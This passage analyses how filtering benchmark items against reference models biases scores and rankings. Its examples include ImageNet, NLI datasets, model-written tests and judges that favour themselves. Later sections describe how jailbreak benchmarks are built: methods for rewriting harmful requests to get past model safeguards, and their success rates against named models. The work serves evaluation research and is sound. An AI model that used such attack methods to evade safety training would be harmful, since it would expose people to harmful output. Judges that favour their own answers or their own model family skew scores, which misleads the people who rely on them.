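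The proof doesn't cover fresh runs. For example, 100 attacks might each beat model A with probability 0.2, while 20 of them beat model B with probability 0.9 and the other 80 never do. Across the pool, the attack success rate is 20% against A and 18% against B. The "any" rule keeps about 18 of the 20 attacks that can beat B but only about 16 of the other 80. When the kept attacks are run again, the success rate is still 20% against A but rises to about 48% against B.

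The proof also doesn't cover held-out models, because the filter can drop items that they would have failed. Suppose 20 out of 100 attacks succeed against the only reference model, and the filter keeps only those 20. One held-out model fails 15 of them and nothing else. Another fails five of them and 30 of the others. Their attack success rates are 15% and 35% on the full pool but 75% and 25% on the filtered set, so the better model looks much worse after filtering.

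A majority rule keeps only the attacks that succeed against most of the reference models. It can change the models' ranking, even when they answer deterministically, because it discards attacks that only one model fails. For example, suppose three reference models face 1,000 attacks. Model A alone fails 300, A and B both fail another 50, and B and C both fail another 100. The attack success rates are 35% for A, 15% for B and 10% for C. The rule keeps only the last two groups, 150 attacks in total. On these, the rates are 33% for A, 100% for B and 67% for C, so A moves from weakest to strongest in the ranking.

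Tensor Trust used this rule, so Claude Instant's lead over the other two reference models may come partly from having different weaknesses rather than fewer.

Under the **all** rule, an item stays only if its attack succeeds against every reference model. These models therefore all have a 100% attack success rate on the runs used for selection, so those runs can't rank them. Fresh runs can reverse the order the models had before filtering. With two reference models, A looks worse than B on fresh runs whenever the average of p_A × p_B × (p_A − p_B) over the unfiltered pool is positive, where p_A and p_B are an attack's probabilities of success against each model. The product p_A × p_B gives most of the weight to attacks that are dangerous to both models and little to attacks that threaten only one.

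For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 attacks beat A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.6. Another 200 beat B with probability 0.8 and never beat A, and the remaining 700 beat neither. On the full pool, A's attack success rate is 9% and B's is 22%. Only attacks from the first group can pass the filter, and on those A's rate is 90% and B's is 60%. Anyone using the filtered scores to choose between the two would wrongly pick B, unless they cared only about attacks that work on both.

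### The ImageNet replication

Computer vision researchers had a similar problem with human annotators in place of reference models. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs on which researchers had tested image classifiers for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined whether all that testing had overfitted the classifiers to one set of images. They returned to the photo site Flickr and built a new test set of 10,000 images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. To make the new images comparable with the old ones, they matched the two sets on selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who agree that an image shows the object in its label. At least ten workers judged each image.

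Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new images, and the best classifier on the original set dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the ranking hardly changed, and each extra point on the original set went with about 1.1 points on the new one. If years of tuning had overfitted the classifiers to the original set, later classifiers should have gained less on the new set than on the original. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

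They also found that small choices in selection had large effects. Compared with the original set, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher on the Flickr images that workers selected most often and 11.8 points lower on the matched images. Both sets came from the same pool, and they had checked the labels by hand.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) traced most of the drop to noise in the selection frequencies, which are rough estimates because each comes from only ten workers. Most Flickr candidates are poor matches for their label, so if one has a measured frequency of 0.75, its true frequency is probably lower. ImageNet's images had already passed a quality check, so the same measurement is more likely to be an underestimate for one of them. Matching images by measured frequency therefore pairs ImageNet images with worse Flickr ones, even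 though the workers' errors average out to zero for each image.

Engstrom and colleagues compare this to looking for coins that always land heads. If you flip many fair coins ten times each, about one in 1,000 will land heads every time. Those coins have the same record as a rigged coin, and only new flips can tell them apart.

They also worked out a simple model of the effect. If n workers judge each image, the new set is a mixture of the intended distribution, with weight n ÷ (n + α + β), and the unfiltered pool, with the remaining weight. The numbers α and β describe the spread of selection frequencies in the pool. Adding workers shrinks the unfiltered pool's share but never eliminates it. If α and β are both 2, that share is 29% with ten workers and 9% with forty.

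To measure the real bias, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each image. In the 2019 data, the new images had a slightly higher average selection frequency than the old ones, 73% to 71%. In the data from the 40 workers, the new images had a lower average, 80.7% to 85.2%. After the researchers corrected statistically for this difference, the accuracy gap shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6 ± 1.5. The extra gain for better classifiers also disappeared, as each additional point of accuracy on the old set now corresponded to 1.01 points on the new one. This weakens one argument that the classifiers had not overfit, but the corrected results still show no sign of the diminishing returns that Recht and colleagues had looked for.

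Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) later offered another explanation in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*. Many photographs show several objects, but the usual score accepts only one label. By their count, about 48% of the new images have more than one valid label, compared with about 16% of the old ones. Across the 315 classifiers they tested, accuracy dropped by roughly 6 to 14 points with the usual score, and by 0 to 11 points when any valid label was accepted. Images with several valid labels probably explain part of the gap, but the two label counts come from different annotation projects. An earlier check of 1,000 images from each set, which they cite, put the figures much closer together, at 34.4% and 30.0%.

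The two explanations may overlap, since workers may be less likely to select a cluttered image. Either way, ImageNet shows that noisy selection can shift scores by several points even when nobody is trying to make the test harder. Recht and colleagues had at least ten judgments per image, while a builder who runs each attack once on each reference model has only one result per attack from each model.

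ImageNet's ranking also survived much better than the examples above suggest. Recht and colleagues sketch a model that could explain this, though they don't claim it is the true cause. In the model, each image has a single difficulty, each classifier has a single level of skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends on skill minus difficulty. The more skilful classifier is then better on every image, so no choice of images can reverse the expected order on fresh runs. The same holds for R and M in the 1,000-pair example, where filtering changed the gap but not the order. The order can reverse only when models are weak on different items. Human annotators also selected the ImageNet images, so no classifier's errors decided which ones entered the set.

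### Does filtering again help?

If a benchmark fits its reference model too closely, the builders can filter again with a newer one, as Nie and colleagues did in Adversarial NLI. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) studies what repeating this process can achieve. In its basic design, each round trains a model whose error on the current data is at most ε. Annotators then find the model's errors across the whole population of interest. The next round's data mix these errors with the original data and the errors from all earlier rounds. The paper measures success by the error of the models' majority vote on the whole population.

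If training were perfect, no two models would make the same mistake, so a majority vote of three would always be right. Imperfect training can still bring the vote's error down to the order of ε² after three rounds, provided that the starting data resemble the population. For example, if ε is 10%, the vote's error is about 1%, up to a constant factor.

More rounds may not help. Shirali and colleagues proved that in some cases the error stays at or above ε²/8, no matter how many rounds follow or how the builders weight them. As the mixture grows, each part makes up a smaller share of it, so a model can have a low error on the whole mixture while failing many cases that earlier models got right.

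This is a worst case, so the team also ran simulations on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and SNLI, the older inference dataset. In both, the error levelled off above zero, although a perfect solution existed. A more complicated design lowers the error to the order of ε³, with a worst case of ε³/2. It runs nine rounds of model building, in three linked sets of three, and combines their votes.

The theory is about whether the collected data lead to better models, not whether the benchmark ranks models fairly. It also assumes that annotators can find a model's errors and sample them evenly. Real annotators can't do this, which makes the theory's limits more convincing and its promised gains less so. If the share of randomly labelled items is larger than ε, these items can come to make up a substantial part of the data, because no model can learn to predict them. Repeatedly filtering against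 the latest model can keep a benchmark hard for that model, but doesn't guarantee that each new round will cover more of the population.

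## Are the reference models and their relatives ranked unfairly?

The covariance formula predicts that a filter hurts the reference model most, followed by models that fail on the same items, but it doesn't give the size of this effect in practice. To measure it, researchers need scores from before the filter and several filters to compare, and Phang and colleagues had both.

### Eighteen models take turns as the filter

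The team tested 18 pretrained language models, from a MiniBERTa with about 45 million parameters to a DeBERTa with 1.5 billion, on four datasets. MNLI and SNLI are inference tasks with three possible labels, and Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense. The team used each model in turn as the reference model for filtering each dataset, then evaluated all 18 on every filtered test. This gave 1,296 combinations of reference model, dataset and evaluated model, with results averaged over repeated runs.

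The filter was a version of AFLite adapted for test sets. It had no limit on how many items a pass could delete, and in most cases the first pass removed more than half of them.

Each model had two versions. One had a small amount of extra training on the task and supplied the embeddings for the filter, while the other had the full training and was evaluated. So when a model was evaluated on a test filtered by "itself", the filter actually used a close relative with the same pretrained base. The experiment therefore helps show how filtering affects a reference model's relatives.

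Filtering lowered scores for nearly every model, and filtering with stronger reference models lowered them more. On the full MNLI test, most models scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest model, a large DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, where random guessing would score about 33%. Scores on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA fell less and mostly stayed well above chance. But the weakest few models did slightly better on three of the datasets as the filter got stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on simple cues, and that filtering with another weak model leaves mostly items where those cues lead to the wrong answer.

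The ranking also changed with the choice of reference model, even when the team ignored cases where a model was tested on data filtered with its own base model. The distortion was worst on MNLI and SNLI with strong filters. On the two common-sense datasets, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order depended on the filter.

Models did worst when the filter used their own base. Compared with their rank on the full test, all but the weakest fell several places, and none rose. (The weakest were already at the bottom, so they couldn't fall.)

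### Bias or noise?

Phang and colleagues offer a more innocent explanation for the unstable rankings. If a strong filter leaves only items that are very hard for every model, all the models will score near chance. On MNLI and SNLI, the models scored between about 35% and 45%. When 18 models score within a range that narrow, a few lucky answers can move a model several places in the ranking.

Even before filtering, the five best models were within one percentage point of each other on the full MNLI test, so a fall of several places could reflect a very small change in accuracy. A ranking also doesn't show how much accuracy each model lost.

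Noise is a good explanation for much of the general reshuffling, but it doesn't explain the drops in rank that occurred when a model's own base did the filtering. Random changes would pull the best models down, since they can't go any higher, but would also push some lower-ranked models up, and no model moved up in those cases. The accuracy scores fit this pattern, since filtering lowered the reference model's score more than the others' on average.

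*MMGist* (2026), a much newer benchmark, suggests that filtering can lower scores a lot with little change in rankings. It cut a pool of 23,250 questions involving images to 7,262, aiming to remove those that were too easy or that models could answer with little use of the image. The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points, but the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.98 (1 would mean an identical order). The top three models stayed the same, and 25 of the 27 moved by at most two places.

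Unlike the MNLI scores, these stayed spread out, and the gap between the five best and five worst models grew from 26.9 to 32.3 points. This fits the noise explanation, since the ranking held up where the models' scores remained far apart after filtering. It doesn't rule out a penalty for particular models, because a rank correlation over 27 models can stay high even if one or two are ranked unfairly.

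### Labels that people disagree about

People also disagreed more about the items that survived filtering. Five people had labelled each item in the MNLI and SNLI tests, and an item counted as valid only if at least three agreed. Average agreement was 88.5% on the full MNLI test and 73.2% on the items that survived the strongest filter. This drop is bigger than it looks because the minimum possible agreement was 60%. SNLI agreement fell from 88.1% to the same 73.2%.

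Annotator agreement was about 90% on the items removed in the first pass, whichever model did the filtering. So the filter removed clear cases, and disputed ones made up a growing share of what remained. Phang and colleagues can't say which of these are difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled. They point out that disagreement can be useful if a benchmark asks models to predict the distribution of people's answers. But the ordinary accuracy score counts only the majority answer as correct. A one-point difference between two models on such a test may come from questions on which two of five people would have chosen the "wrong" model's answer.

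Phang and colleagues note that using several reference models at once might reduce the penalty on any one of them. That wouldn't fix this problem, because agreement fell with every reference model they tried.

### When people write against the model

The team also looked at two datasets whose writers had tried to fool a model while getting its responses in real time. For one of them, Adversarial NLI, the team trained their models only on SNLI and MNLI, then tested them on each of the dataset's three rounds. In the first round, about half of the models scored at chance and the stronger ones scored well above it. In the second and third rounds, most models scored at chance, apart from the largest DeBERTa models.

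RoBERTa-Large, the reference model for those two later rounds, scored markedly below chance. Random guessing should get about a third of the answers right, so a model that scores much lower must be systematically choosing wrong answers.

The tested copy of RoBERTa differed from the copies the writers had worked against, which had also been trained on data from earlier rounds of Adversarial NLI. Those copies' mistakes still carried over to it. The other models in the experiment had the same training data as the tested copy and mostly scored at chance, so the shared mistakes most likely come from RoBERTa's pretrained base.

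The second dataset, AdversarialQA, contains questions about passages. Its builders collected a separate set of questions against each of three models, and the results were broadly similar. But only two reference models from these datasets, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, were among the 18 models tested, so Phang and colleagues treat this part of their evidence as tentative.

### The 2022 version

Phang and colleagues published a one-page abstract of the work at a 2022 workshop. It adds a third way to make a test harder, TextFooler, which makes small changes to existing examples until a model gets them wrong. The abstract reports that all three methods lowered scores, that stronger reference models lowered them further, and that rankings could be unstable. It gives no separate figures for TextFooler.

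The overall conclusions are the same in the 2021 and 2022 abstracts. The 2022 version keeps the finding about annotator agreement and gives slightly more cautious advice, but it leaves out the disproportionate effect on the reference model that the 2021 version mentioned. We shouldn't read much into this omission, since a one-page abstract has to leave out most things and nothing in it contradicts the earlier result.

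The bigger limitation is the experiment's age. Nearly all the models were text classifiers that are small by current standards, and each had to be trained on the task. Modern chat models from different developers share many of their errors, so penalties could carry over to other families more than they did in 2021. Zhang and colleagues partly tested this for attacks by removing a model family from their reference set.

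### Models that write the test

Many benchmark builders also use models to write the items. This tends to produce the opposite bias, with a model scoring better on the questions it wrote.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, had seven models each write benchmarks in mathematics and language understanding, including the answer keys. All seven then took all the tests. Some tests are easier than others, so the team divided each model's score by the average score of a comparison group on the same test. They did the same on a human-written benchmark and subtracted:

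self-bias = relative score on the model's own test − relative score on the human-written test

The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. These figures are relative to the comparison group's average score, so if that group averages 60%, a self-bias of 0.103 means a difference of about six percentage points.

To find the cause, Yuan and colleagues changed one factor at a time. When each model reworded human-written questions but they kept the human answers, the bias in mathematics was 0.021. When the model wrote the questions and OpenAI's o3-mini, standing in for a human, reworded and answered them, the bias was 0.025. When they kept the human questions but used the model's own answers as the answer key, the bias was 0.092.

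Wrong answer keys were therefore the main problem. A model that makes the same mistake when it writes the key and when it takes the test gets a point for it, while a better model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Yuan and colleagues attribute 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding to wrong keys. Those percentages are shares of the sum of the three effects. In both subjects that sum is larger than the bias they measured on the whole test, so the effects must overlap.

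The human-written baseline is also a problem. Some models did relatively badly on nearly every machine-written test, and the team traced this to those models having seen the human benchmark during training. Their scores on it were too high, so they looked worse on any new test. Measured self-bias can therefore be too low for a model that has memorised the old questions and too high for one that hasn't.

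Combining questions from several models reduces self-bias, since each model writes only part of the test. After some other corrections, the remaining self-bias in mathematics was 0.031 when three models wrote the questions and 0.008 when seven did.

### Writing the questions and grading the answers

Translation has no single correct answer, so researchers may also ask a model to grade the results. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 as graders. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, which are less common in training data. All three translated the texts into English, and the model that wrote each text graded its translations.

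Each model ranked itself first. In the table, a lower number means a better average rank:

| Model being ranked | Gemini writes and grades | GPT-4.1 writes and grades | Claude writes and grades |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Xu and colleagues define self-bias here as the rank a model gives itself minus the average rank it gets from the other two. The values are −0.26 for Gemini, −0.29 for GPT-4.1 and −0.55 for Claude, where a negative number means that the model ranks itself better than the other two rank it. These figures are in ranks, so we can't compare them with those from Yuan and colleagues. The other two models are also biased, so the average of their rankings is only a proxy for a model's true rank.

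The team then kept the model-written texts but graded the translations with MetricX-QE, a separate program for scoring translations. The bias shrank to −0.12 for Gemini, −0.24 for GPT-4.1 and −0.09 for Claude. So writing the texts alone gave each model some advantage, and grading the translations as well made it larger. But the two effects don't simply add up. When GPT-4.1 only graded translations of human-written texts, its bias was −0.44, larger than when it did both jobs.

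Xu and colleagues trace the writing advantage to a lack of variety. In Bemba and Aymara, 22.3% of Gemini's texts and 5.8% of GPT-4.1's were heavily repetitive. Each model translated its own repetitive texts better than the others did. The bias was smaller for all three models when the team kept only the most varied quarter of each model's texts than when it kept only the least varied quarter.

The bias was much weaker when the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara. The team also tested open-ended chat questions and reports a bias near zero in English and Korean. That's true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 had a bias of about −0.21 in both languages, close to its −0.22 in Bemba.

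Models used as judges can also favour their relatives. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT judges tended to give higher scores to other models from their own families, after adjusting for answer quality. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reviews the evidence and describes self-preference in judging as real but small and uneven. One of the studies it covers found that judges from four open model families raised their relatives' results by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

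### Does the author's advantage always appear?

Some newer benchmarks divide the question writing among several models and check for this bias. *OenoBench* (Khudov, 2026) is a benchmark about wine. Five models and a set of fixed templates turned facts from registries, journals and reference sites into its 3,266 multiple-choice questions. Because the facts came from outside sources, the models couldn't simply write their own mistakes into the answer key.

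Claude models still scored 9 to 10 points higher on questions written by Claude than on the rest. OpenAI's models showed no difference on OpenAI's questions, and Google's scored 6 to 10 points lower on Google's. Every model scored lower on Google's questions, so that result doesn't mean Gemini is biased against itself. Claude's questions were easier only for Claude. Comparing with other models is essential because the gap between a model's scores on its own questions and on the rest doesn't separate familiarity from difficulty.

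The reverse mistake is to compare a model's relatives with all other models on a single test. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) did this for tests written by four model families, and found gaps of −0.57 to −0.24 for three of them and +2.00 for Claude. These gaps are small, but they include any difference in general ability between the families, which could hide a real advantage or create a false one.

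In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) found that models had almost no average advantage on tool-use tasks written by models from their own family. Across the models whose families had written some of the tasks, the mean advantage was 0.5 points and the median was −0.2. But GLM-5.1 solved 71.9% of its own family's tasks and only 46.4% of the others. Without its family's tasks, it dropped from second place to third. When the team excluded own-family tasks for every model, the rest of the leaderboard hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.997.

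The way this benchmark was built may explain why some models gained. A task could be included only if the model exploring it had completed it once, and that model's solution became the basis for scoring. During the test, a recording replaces the live tools, so a model that takes a completely new approach gets an error. A relative of the exploring model that works in a similar way is less likely to get this error.

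### What if the same model writes and filters?

The two biases have opposite signs. A filter keeps the items that the reference model gets wrong, which counts against that model. A model that writes items supplies questions with the answers it would give, or tasks it has already completed, so those items start out in its favour.

Suppose model A writes the questions and model B filters them. A gets the author's advantage and B gets the filter's penalty. These biases can reinforce each other, so A may rank above B even if they're equally good.

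If one model both writes the questions and is the model they are filtered against, the filtering will usually affect its score more than the writing does. Suppose a model writes 1,000 questions, and 120 of its answer keys are wrong, close to the error rate that Yuan and colleagues estimated. It then answers all the questions again and contradicts its own key on 10% of the 880 questions with a correct key and on 40% of the 120 with a wrong one, where its knowledge is less reliable. The filter keeps the 88 + 48 = 136 questions on which the model contradicted itself.

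A model that answers the same way every time now scores zero on the test it wrote. This removes its advantage as the author, but the share of wrong answer keys has risen from 12% to 35%. Other models lose points for correct answers on the 48 questions with wrong keys. Running the model again may restore part of its score but can't correct the keys, so human checking matters even more when the same model has written and filtered the questions.

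### Does an author resist its own attacks?

A model can score better on questions it wrote because it knows the answers. An attack has no answer to know, so a model may have no advantage against attacks it wrote. It may even be at a disadvantage, since a request in its own style might be more persuasive to it.

Liu and colleagues tested this with their Japanese medical attacks, written by four models. For each of three families, they compared 300 conversations written by that family with 300 written by others. To adjust for each model's general safety and each conversation's difficulty, they subtracted the model's average safety score and the conversation's average. On a scale from 1 to 10, Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on attacks written by Claude. Gemini and Qwen showed no clear difference.

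Claude may look worse on its own attacks because it is especially good at attacking itself, or because it writes milder attacks than the other models do. Claude models averaged 8.81 on this scale, so they had little room to improve, and milder attacks would raise the other models' scores by more than Claude's could rise. After the subtraction, Claude would look worse on its own attacks even if it had resisted nearly all of them. Telling these explanations apart would require a comparison on attacks of similar strength.

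Liu and colleagues also checked whether their filter gave the models in it the expected advantage. They argue that it didn't, because Claude Sonnet 4, which was in the filter, scored 9.06, while Claude Opus 4.1, which wasn't, scored 9.36. This isn't strong evidence, because Opus may be safer by more than 0.3 points on unfiltered requests.

### A current case: APEX-Accounting

The same question applies to *APEX-Accounting*, which used three frontier models to choose its hardest tasks. Two of them appear on its leaderboard, where Claude Opus 4.8 is fourth of nine and Gemini 3.1 Pro is eighth. GPT-5.5 isn't listed, but its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, is third. Claude Fable 5, the successor to Opus 4.8, is first.

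The builders acknowledge that the filter may have lowered the scores of these models and their families, and that it may not affect other models equally. They don't believe this explains the ranking. They used three models from different developers, so the tasks shouldn't reflect one family's particular failures. Successors to two of those models also still came first and third.

This shows that the filter didn't push every related model to the bottom, but not how many points each one lost. On unfiltered tasks, Fable 5 might have had a larger lead, and Opus 4.8 might have overtaken GPT-5.6 Sol, which is only 3.5 points ahead. A successor may also have fixed many of the weaknesses that the filter selected for.

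The builders chose whole worlds (simulated companies) by their average scores, which probably reduced the effect because this depends less on one model's mistakes than keeping individual tasks it failed. However, they judged each world by its 16 hardest tasks, and the finished benchmark has 16 tasks per world, so they presumably selected individual tasks as well.

The builders also published scores on the public development set, which comes from the easiest of the 11 worlds they kept:

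| Model | Connection to the filter | Benchmark | Development set | Difference |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | successor | 56.4% | 67.9% | +11.5 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | none | 52.6% | 52.4% | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | successor | 51.5% | 62.3% | +10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | filter model | 48.0% | 61.8% | +13.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | none | 42.7% | 44.1% | +1.4 |
| Grok 4.5 | none | 40.8% | 51.1% | +10.3 |
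| Kimi K2.7 Code | none | 37.0% | 38.0% | +1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | filter model | 32.4% | 37.0% | +4.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | none | 24.4% | 27.6% | +3.2 |

The four models with a connection to the filter gain 10.2 points on average, and the other five gain 3.1. Opus 4.8 gains the most and moves up to third. This is what we'd expect if the filter had hurt those families, but it's far from proof. The development set has only ten tasks, all about one law firm, and Grok 4.5 gains 10.3 points though it has no connection to the filter. The builders also used the three filter models' scores to rank this world as the easiest of the 11, so it was likely to suit those models.

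As with Tensor Trust, the missing comparison is a set of scores for every model on a random sample of the unfiltered candidates.

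## Do machine-made attacks selected on small models work on held-out models?

Zhang and colleagues made a comparison close to the one that Tensor Trust and APEX-Accounting lack, using machine-made jailbreaks. They drew one set of attacks at random from a pool and selected other sets from the same pool by their success on four small reference models. They ran each set on ten other models. On average, the random attacks succeeded 53.1% of the time and the most heavily selected ones 81.8%.

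Selecting attacks on small models therefore finds ones that work on held-out models. It's harder to tell whether the resulting scores are fair to every model, and the result doesn't hold for all kinds of attack.

### How Jailbreak Distillation builds a benchmark

The method starts from 200 harmful requests, called seed goals, from the safety benchmark HarmBench. Asked plainly, they succeed only 18.4% of the time on the ten models. Attack generators rewrite them to target the four reference models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B. A judge model then marks each reference model's reply to each prompt as a success or failure, and a selection algorithm uses these marks to choose 500 prompts.

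The main version uses four generators, all of which write readable text. One has a language model rewrite the request using persuasion techniques. Another searches a tree of rewrites and refines the promising ones. A third builds a library of strategies by trial and error, and the fourth adjusts its wording based on how likely the target is to begin a compliant reply. A multi-turn version uses four others that spread the attack over a conversation.

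RankBySuccess uses the simple count described earlier and breaks ties at random. BestPerGoal cycles through the seed goals until it has 500 prompts, each time picking the prompt that beats the most reference models not yet beaten by that goal's chosen prompts. CombinedSelection takes the best prompt for each of the 200 goals, then fills the other 300 places with the remaining prompts that have the highest counts.

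BestPerGoal is less selective than its name suggests. Once the prompts chosen for a goal have beaten all four reference models, every other prompt for that goal scores zero, so the algorithm chooses among them without regard to success. It needs two and a half passes to reach 500 prompts, so it can choose up to 300 of them this way.

### Four measures of a benchmark

Zhang and colleagues judge the finished benchmarks by four measures:

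- Effectiveness is the average attack success rate across the held-out models.
- Separability is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. The intervals come from resampling the prompts many times.
- Versatility is the share of seed goals for which at least one prompt succeeds against a given model, averaged over the models.
- Coverage is the share of seed goals that have at least one prompt in the benchmark.

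Suppose there are ten seed goals and the benchmark has prompts for eight of them. If, for each of six goals, at least one prompt works on a model, coverage is 80% and versatility for that model is 60%.

The single-turn results on the ten models were:

| Measure | Random | RankBySuccess | BestPerGoal | CombinedSelection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Effectiveness | 53.1% | 81.8% | 73.3% | 80.3% |
| Separability | 86.7% | 71.1% | 84.4% | 75.6% |
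| Versatility | 66.7% | 66.9% | 85.4% | 81.0% |
| Coverage | 95% | 77.5% | 100% | 100% |

RankBySuccess leaves out 45 of the 200 seed goals. Its attacks succeed far more often than random ones, but they get harmful answers on almost exactly the same share of goals. Much of the extra success comes from having more ways to get the same content.

### Finding weaknesses or telling models apart

Ten models make 45 pairs, so the fall in separability from 86.7% to 71.1% means the benchmark distinguishes 32 pairs instead of 39. In the earlier example with 1,000 attack-defense pairs, filtering widened the gap between two models because few attacks worked on either model at first, so the models' attack success rates had room to move apart. In this pool, more than half the attacks already worked, and selection pushed most models' rates towards 100%.

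The exception is a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a kind of protective training that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful output. RankBySuccess attacks succeed against it only 7.0% of the time, so their success rate on the other nine models must average about 90%. On the five least robust models, the rate ranges from 93.8% to 100%.

Models are hard to rank when their success rates fall within such a narrow band. Suppose 500 random prompts succeed 50% of the time on one model and 60% on another. The confidence intervals run from about 46% to 54% and from 56% to 64%, so the models clearly differ. If selection raises the rates to 94% and 96%, the intervals are narrower but overlap.

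A builder who wants to expose weaknesses would therefore choose RankBySuccess. For comparing models, BestPerGoal is 8.5 points less effective but distinguishes six more pairs of models. This trade-off did not hold in the multi-turn version, where CombinedSelection had both the highest effectiveness (78.1%) and the highest separability (80.0%), while BestPerGoal had the lowest separability (62.2%).

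Separability also doesn't measure whether the models are in the right order. This matters for filtered benchmarks because a filter that penalises one model heavily can raise separability by moving that model's score well away from the others. The confidence intervals don't reveal this problem, since they only show how much a score would vary with a different sample of similar prompts, not with different reference models.

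### How much of the score comes from selection?

The 28.7-point gap between the random and RankBySuccess sets estimates the average selection bias on the ten models. Zhang and colleagues give only the average for the random set, so we can't work out the bias for each model. The bias must differ between models, though, because the circuit-breaker model's rate can have risen by at most 7.0 points, so the other nine must have risen by at least 31 points on average.

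Using only the persuasion attacks would have achieved some of the gain without selecting individual prompts. They succeeded 69.9% of the time, compared with 48.6% to 52.4% for the other three generators. RankBySuccess raised the success rate another 12 points, and it did more than pick persuasion attacks, since the final benchmark draws fairly evenly on all four generators.

The judge may account for part of persuasion's lead. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that persuasion attacks on three models succeeded 52.7% of the time under one judging procedure and 6.7% under another. Jailbreak Distillation uses one judge both to select single-turn prompts and to score them, so prompts that tend to mislead the judge are more likely to be selected and then counted as successes. But Zhang and colleagues checked a multi-turn version of their judge and found that it agreed with the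 majority of three human experts on 98 of 100 conversations. That makes a large distortion less likely, at least in the multi-turn benchmark.

### Which models were held out?

A second test ran the RankBySuccess benchmark on 13 models in five groups:

| Group | Models | From a reference family |
|---|---|---|
| Larger versions | Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.1 70B | both |
| Newer generation | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 4B | both |
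| Other families | Qwen2.5 7B, Phi-4, GPT-4o | none |
| Reasoning models | QwQ-32B, o1, R1-Distill-Llama3-8B | R1-Distill-Llama3-8B |
| Specialised models | Med-RLVR 3B, Code Llama 7B, TxGemma 9B | Code Llama, TxGemma |

The attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time on all of these models, including OpenAI's o1. On 10 of the 13, they succeeded more often than on the reference models.

The comparison with the reference models is less impressive because Llama 2 7B pulls their average down. Zhang and colleagues attribute its low rate to caution, and other researchers have found that it often refuses harmless requests. This group of 13 also leaves out the circuit-breaker model, which scored 7.0%, so the claim that every model scored above 60% doesn't cover it.

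Seven of the 13 models come from the same families as the reference models. TxGemma, for example, is Gemma 2 trained further for drug research. The other six are better evidence of transfer, and all of them were also above 60%, although three are Qwen models or built on one.

GPT-4o also helped write attacks for three of the four multi-turn generators, so it wasn't strictly held out from the multi-turn benchmark. The single-turn persuasion attacks used the older GPT-4.

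### Removing a model family

To find out whether the benchmark is biased against the families of its reference models, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt it without the two Llama reference models, then without the Gemma one. They report how the scores of four related models changed:

| Model | Family removed | Success rate before | Success rate after | Rank |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama | 93.8% | 93.6% | 6th, unchanged |
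| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | Llama | 7.0% | 5.6% | 1st, unchanged |
| Gemma 2 27B | Gemma | 90.2% | 88.6% | 5th to 4th |
| Gemma 3 12B | Gemma | 97.4% | 96.8% | 8th, unchanged |

Zhang and colleagues also compared the rankings of all ten models. Removing Llama reversed the order of three of the 45 pairs, for a rank correlation of 0.87. Removing either Gemma or OLMo reversed two pairs (0.91). They conclude from the changes in scores that there is "no evidence of significant bias" towards the reference families.

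Another of their tests supports this. When they kept all the reference models but rebuilt the benchmark without any of its original prompts, four pairs changed places in the ranking. Replacing the prompts therefore changed the ranking slightly more than removing a whole family did.

Still, all four scores moved in the direction expected from a family penalty. Each change is small enough to be chance, since the largest is a difference of eight successful attacks on 500 prompts. The changes could also have happened without a family penalty. The benchmark became more effective as the team added reference models, so removing some should lower every score a little.

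Comparing the change in the Gemma models' scores with the change in the other models' scores would separate these explanations. If removing Gemma lowered the Gemma models' scores by 1.6 points and the others' by 1.5, there would be little sign of a family penalty. The team must have had scores for all ten models, since it used them to rank the models, but it published only four.

A family penalty would also be hard to detect on this benchmark. The scores had plenty of room to fall, but RankBySuccess favours attacks that work on nearly every model, whichever reference models are used to select them, so most models score near the ceiling on both versions of the benchmark. A weakness that only Gemma has can't add much to Gemma 3 12B's score when 97% of the attacks succeed anyway. The same test on the BestPerGoal benchmark would leave more room for a penalty to show.

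Removing a family's reference models did not fully remove that family from the process. The third generator used an older Gemma model to write some of its attacks, and a Llama model served as the judge. Zhang and colleagues describe removing only the reference models, so the "no Gemma" benchmark probably still contains attacks that Gemma wrote.

### Different families can share weaknesses

Even a perfect removal test would measure only the part of the bias that is specific to one family. If Llama and OLMo fail on the same attacks as Gemma, a filter using only those two will select nearly the same prompts, so Gemma's score will barely change even though selection has raised it well above its score on the pool.

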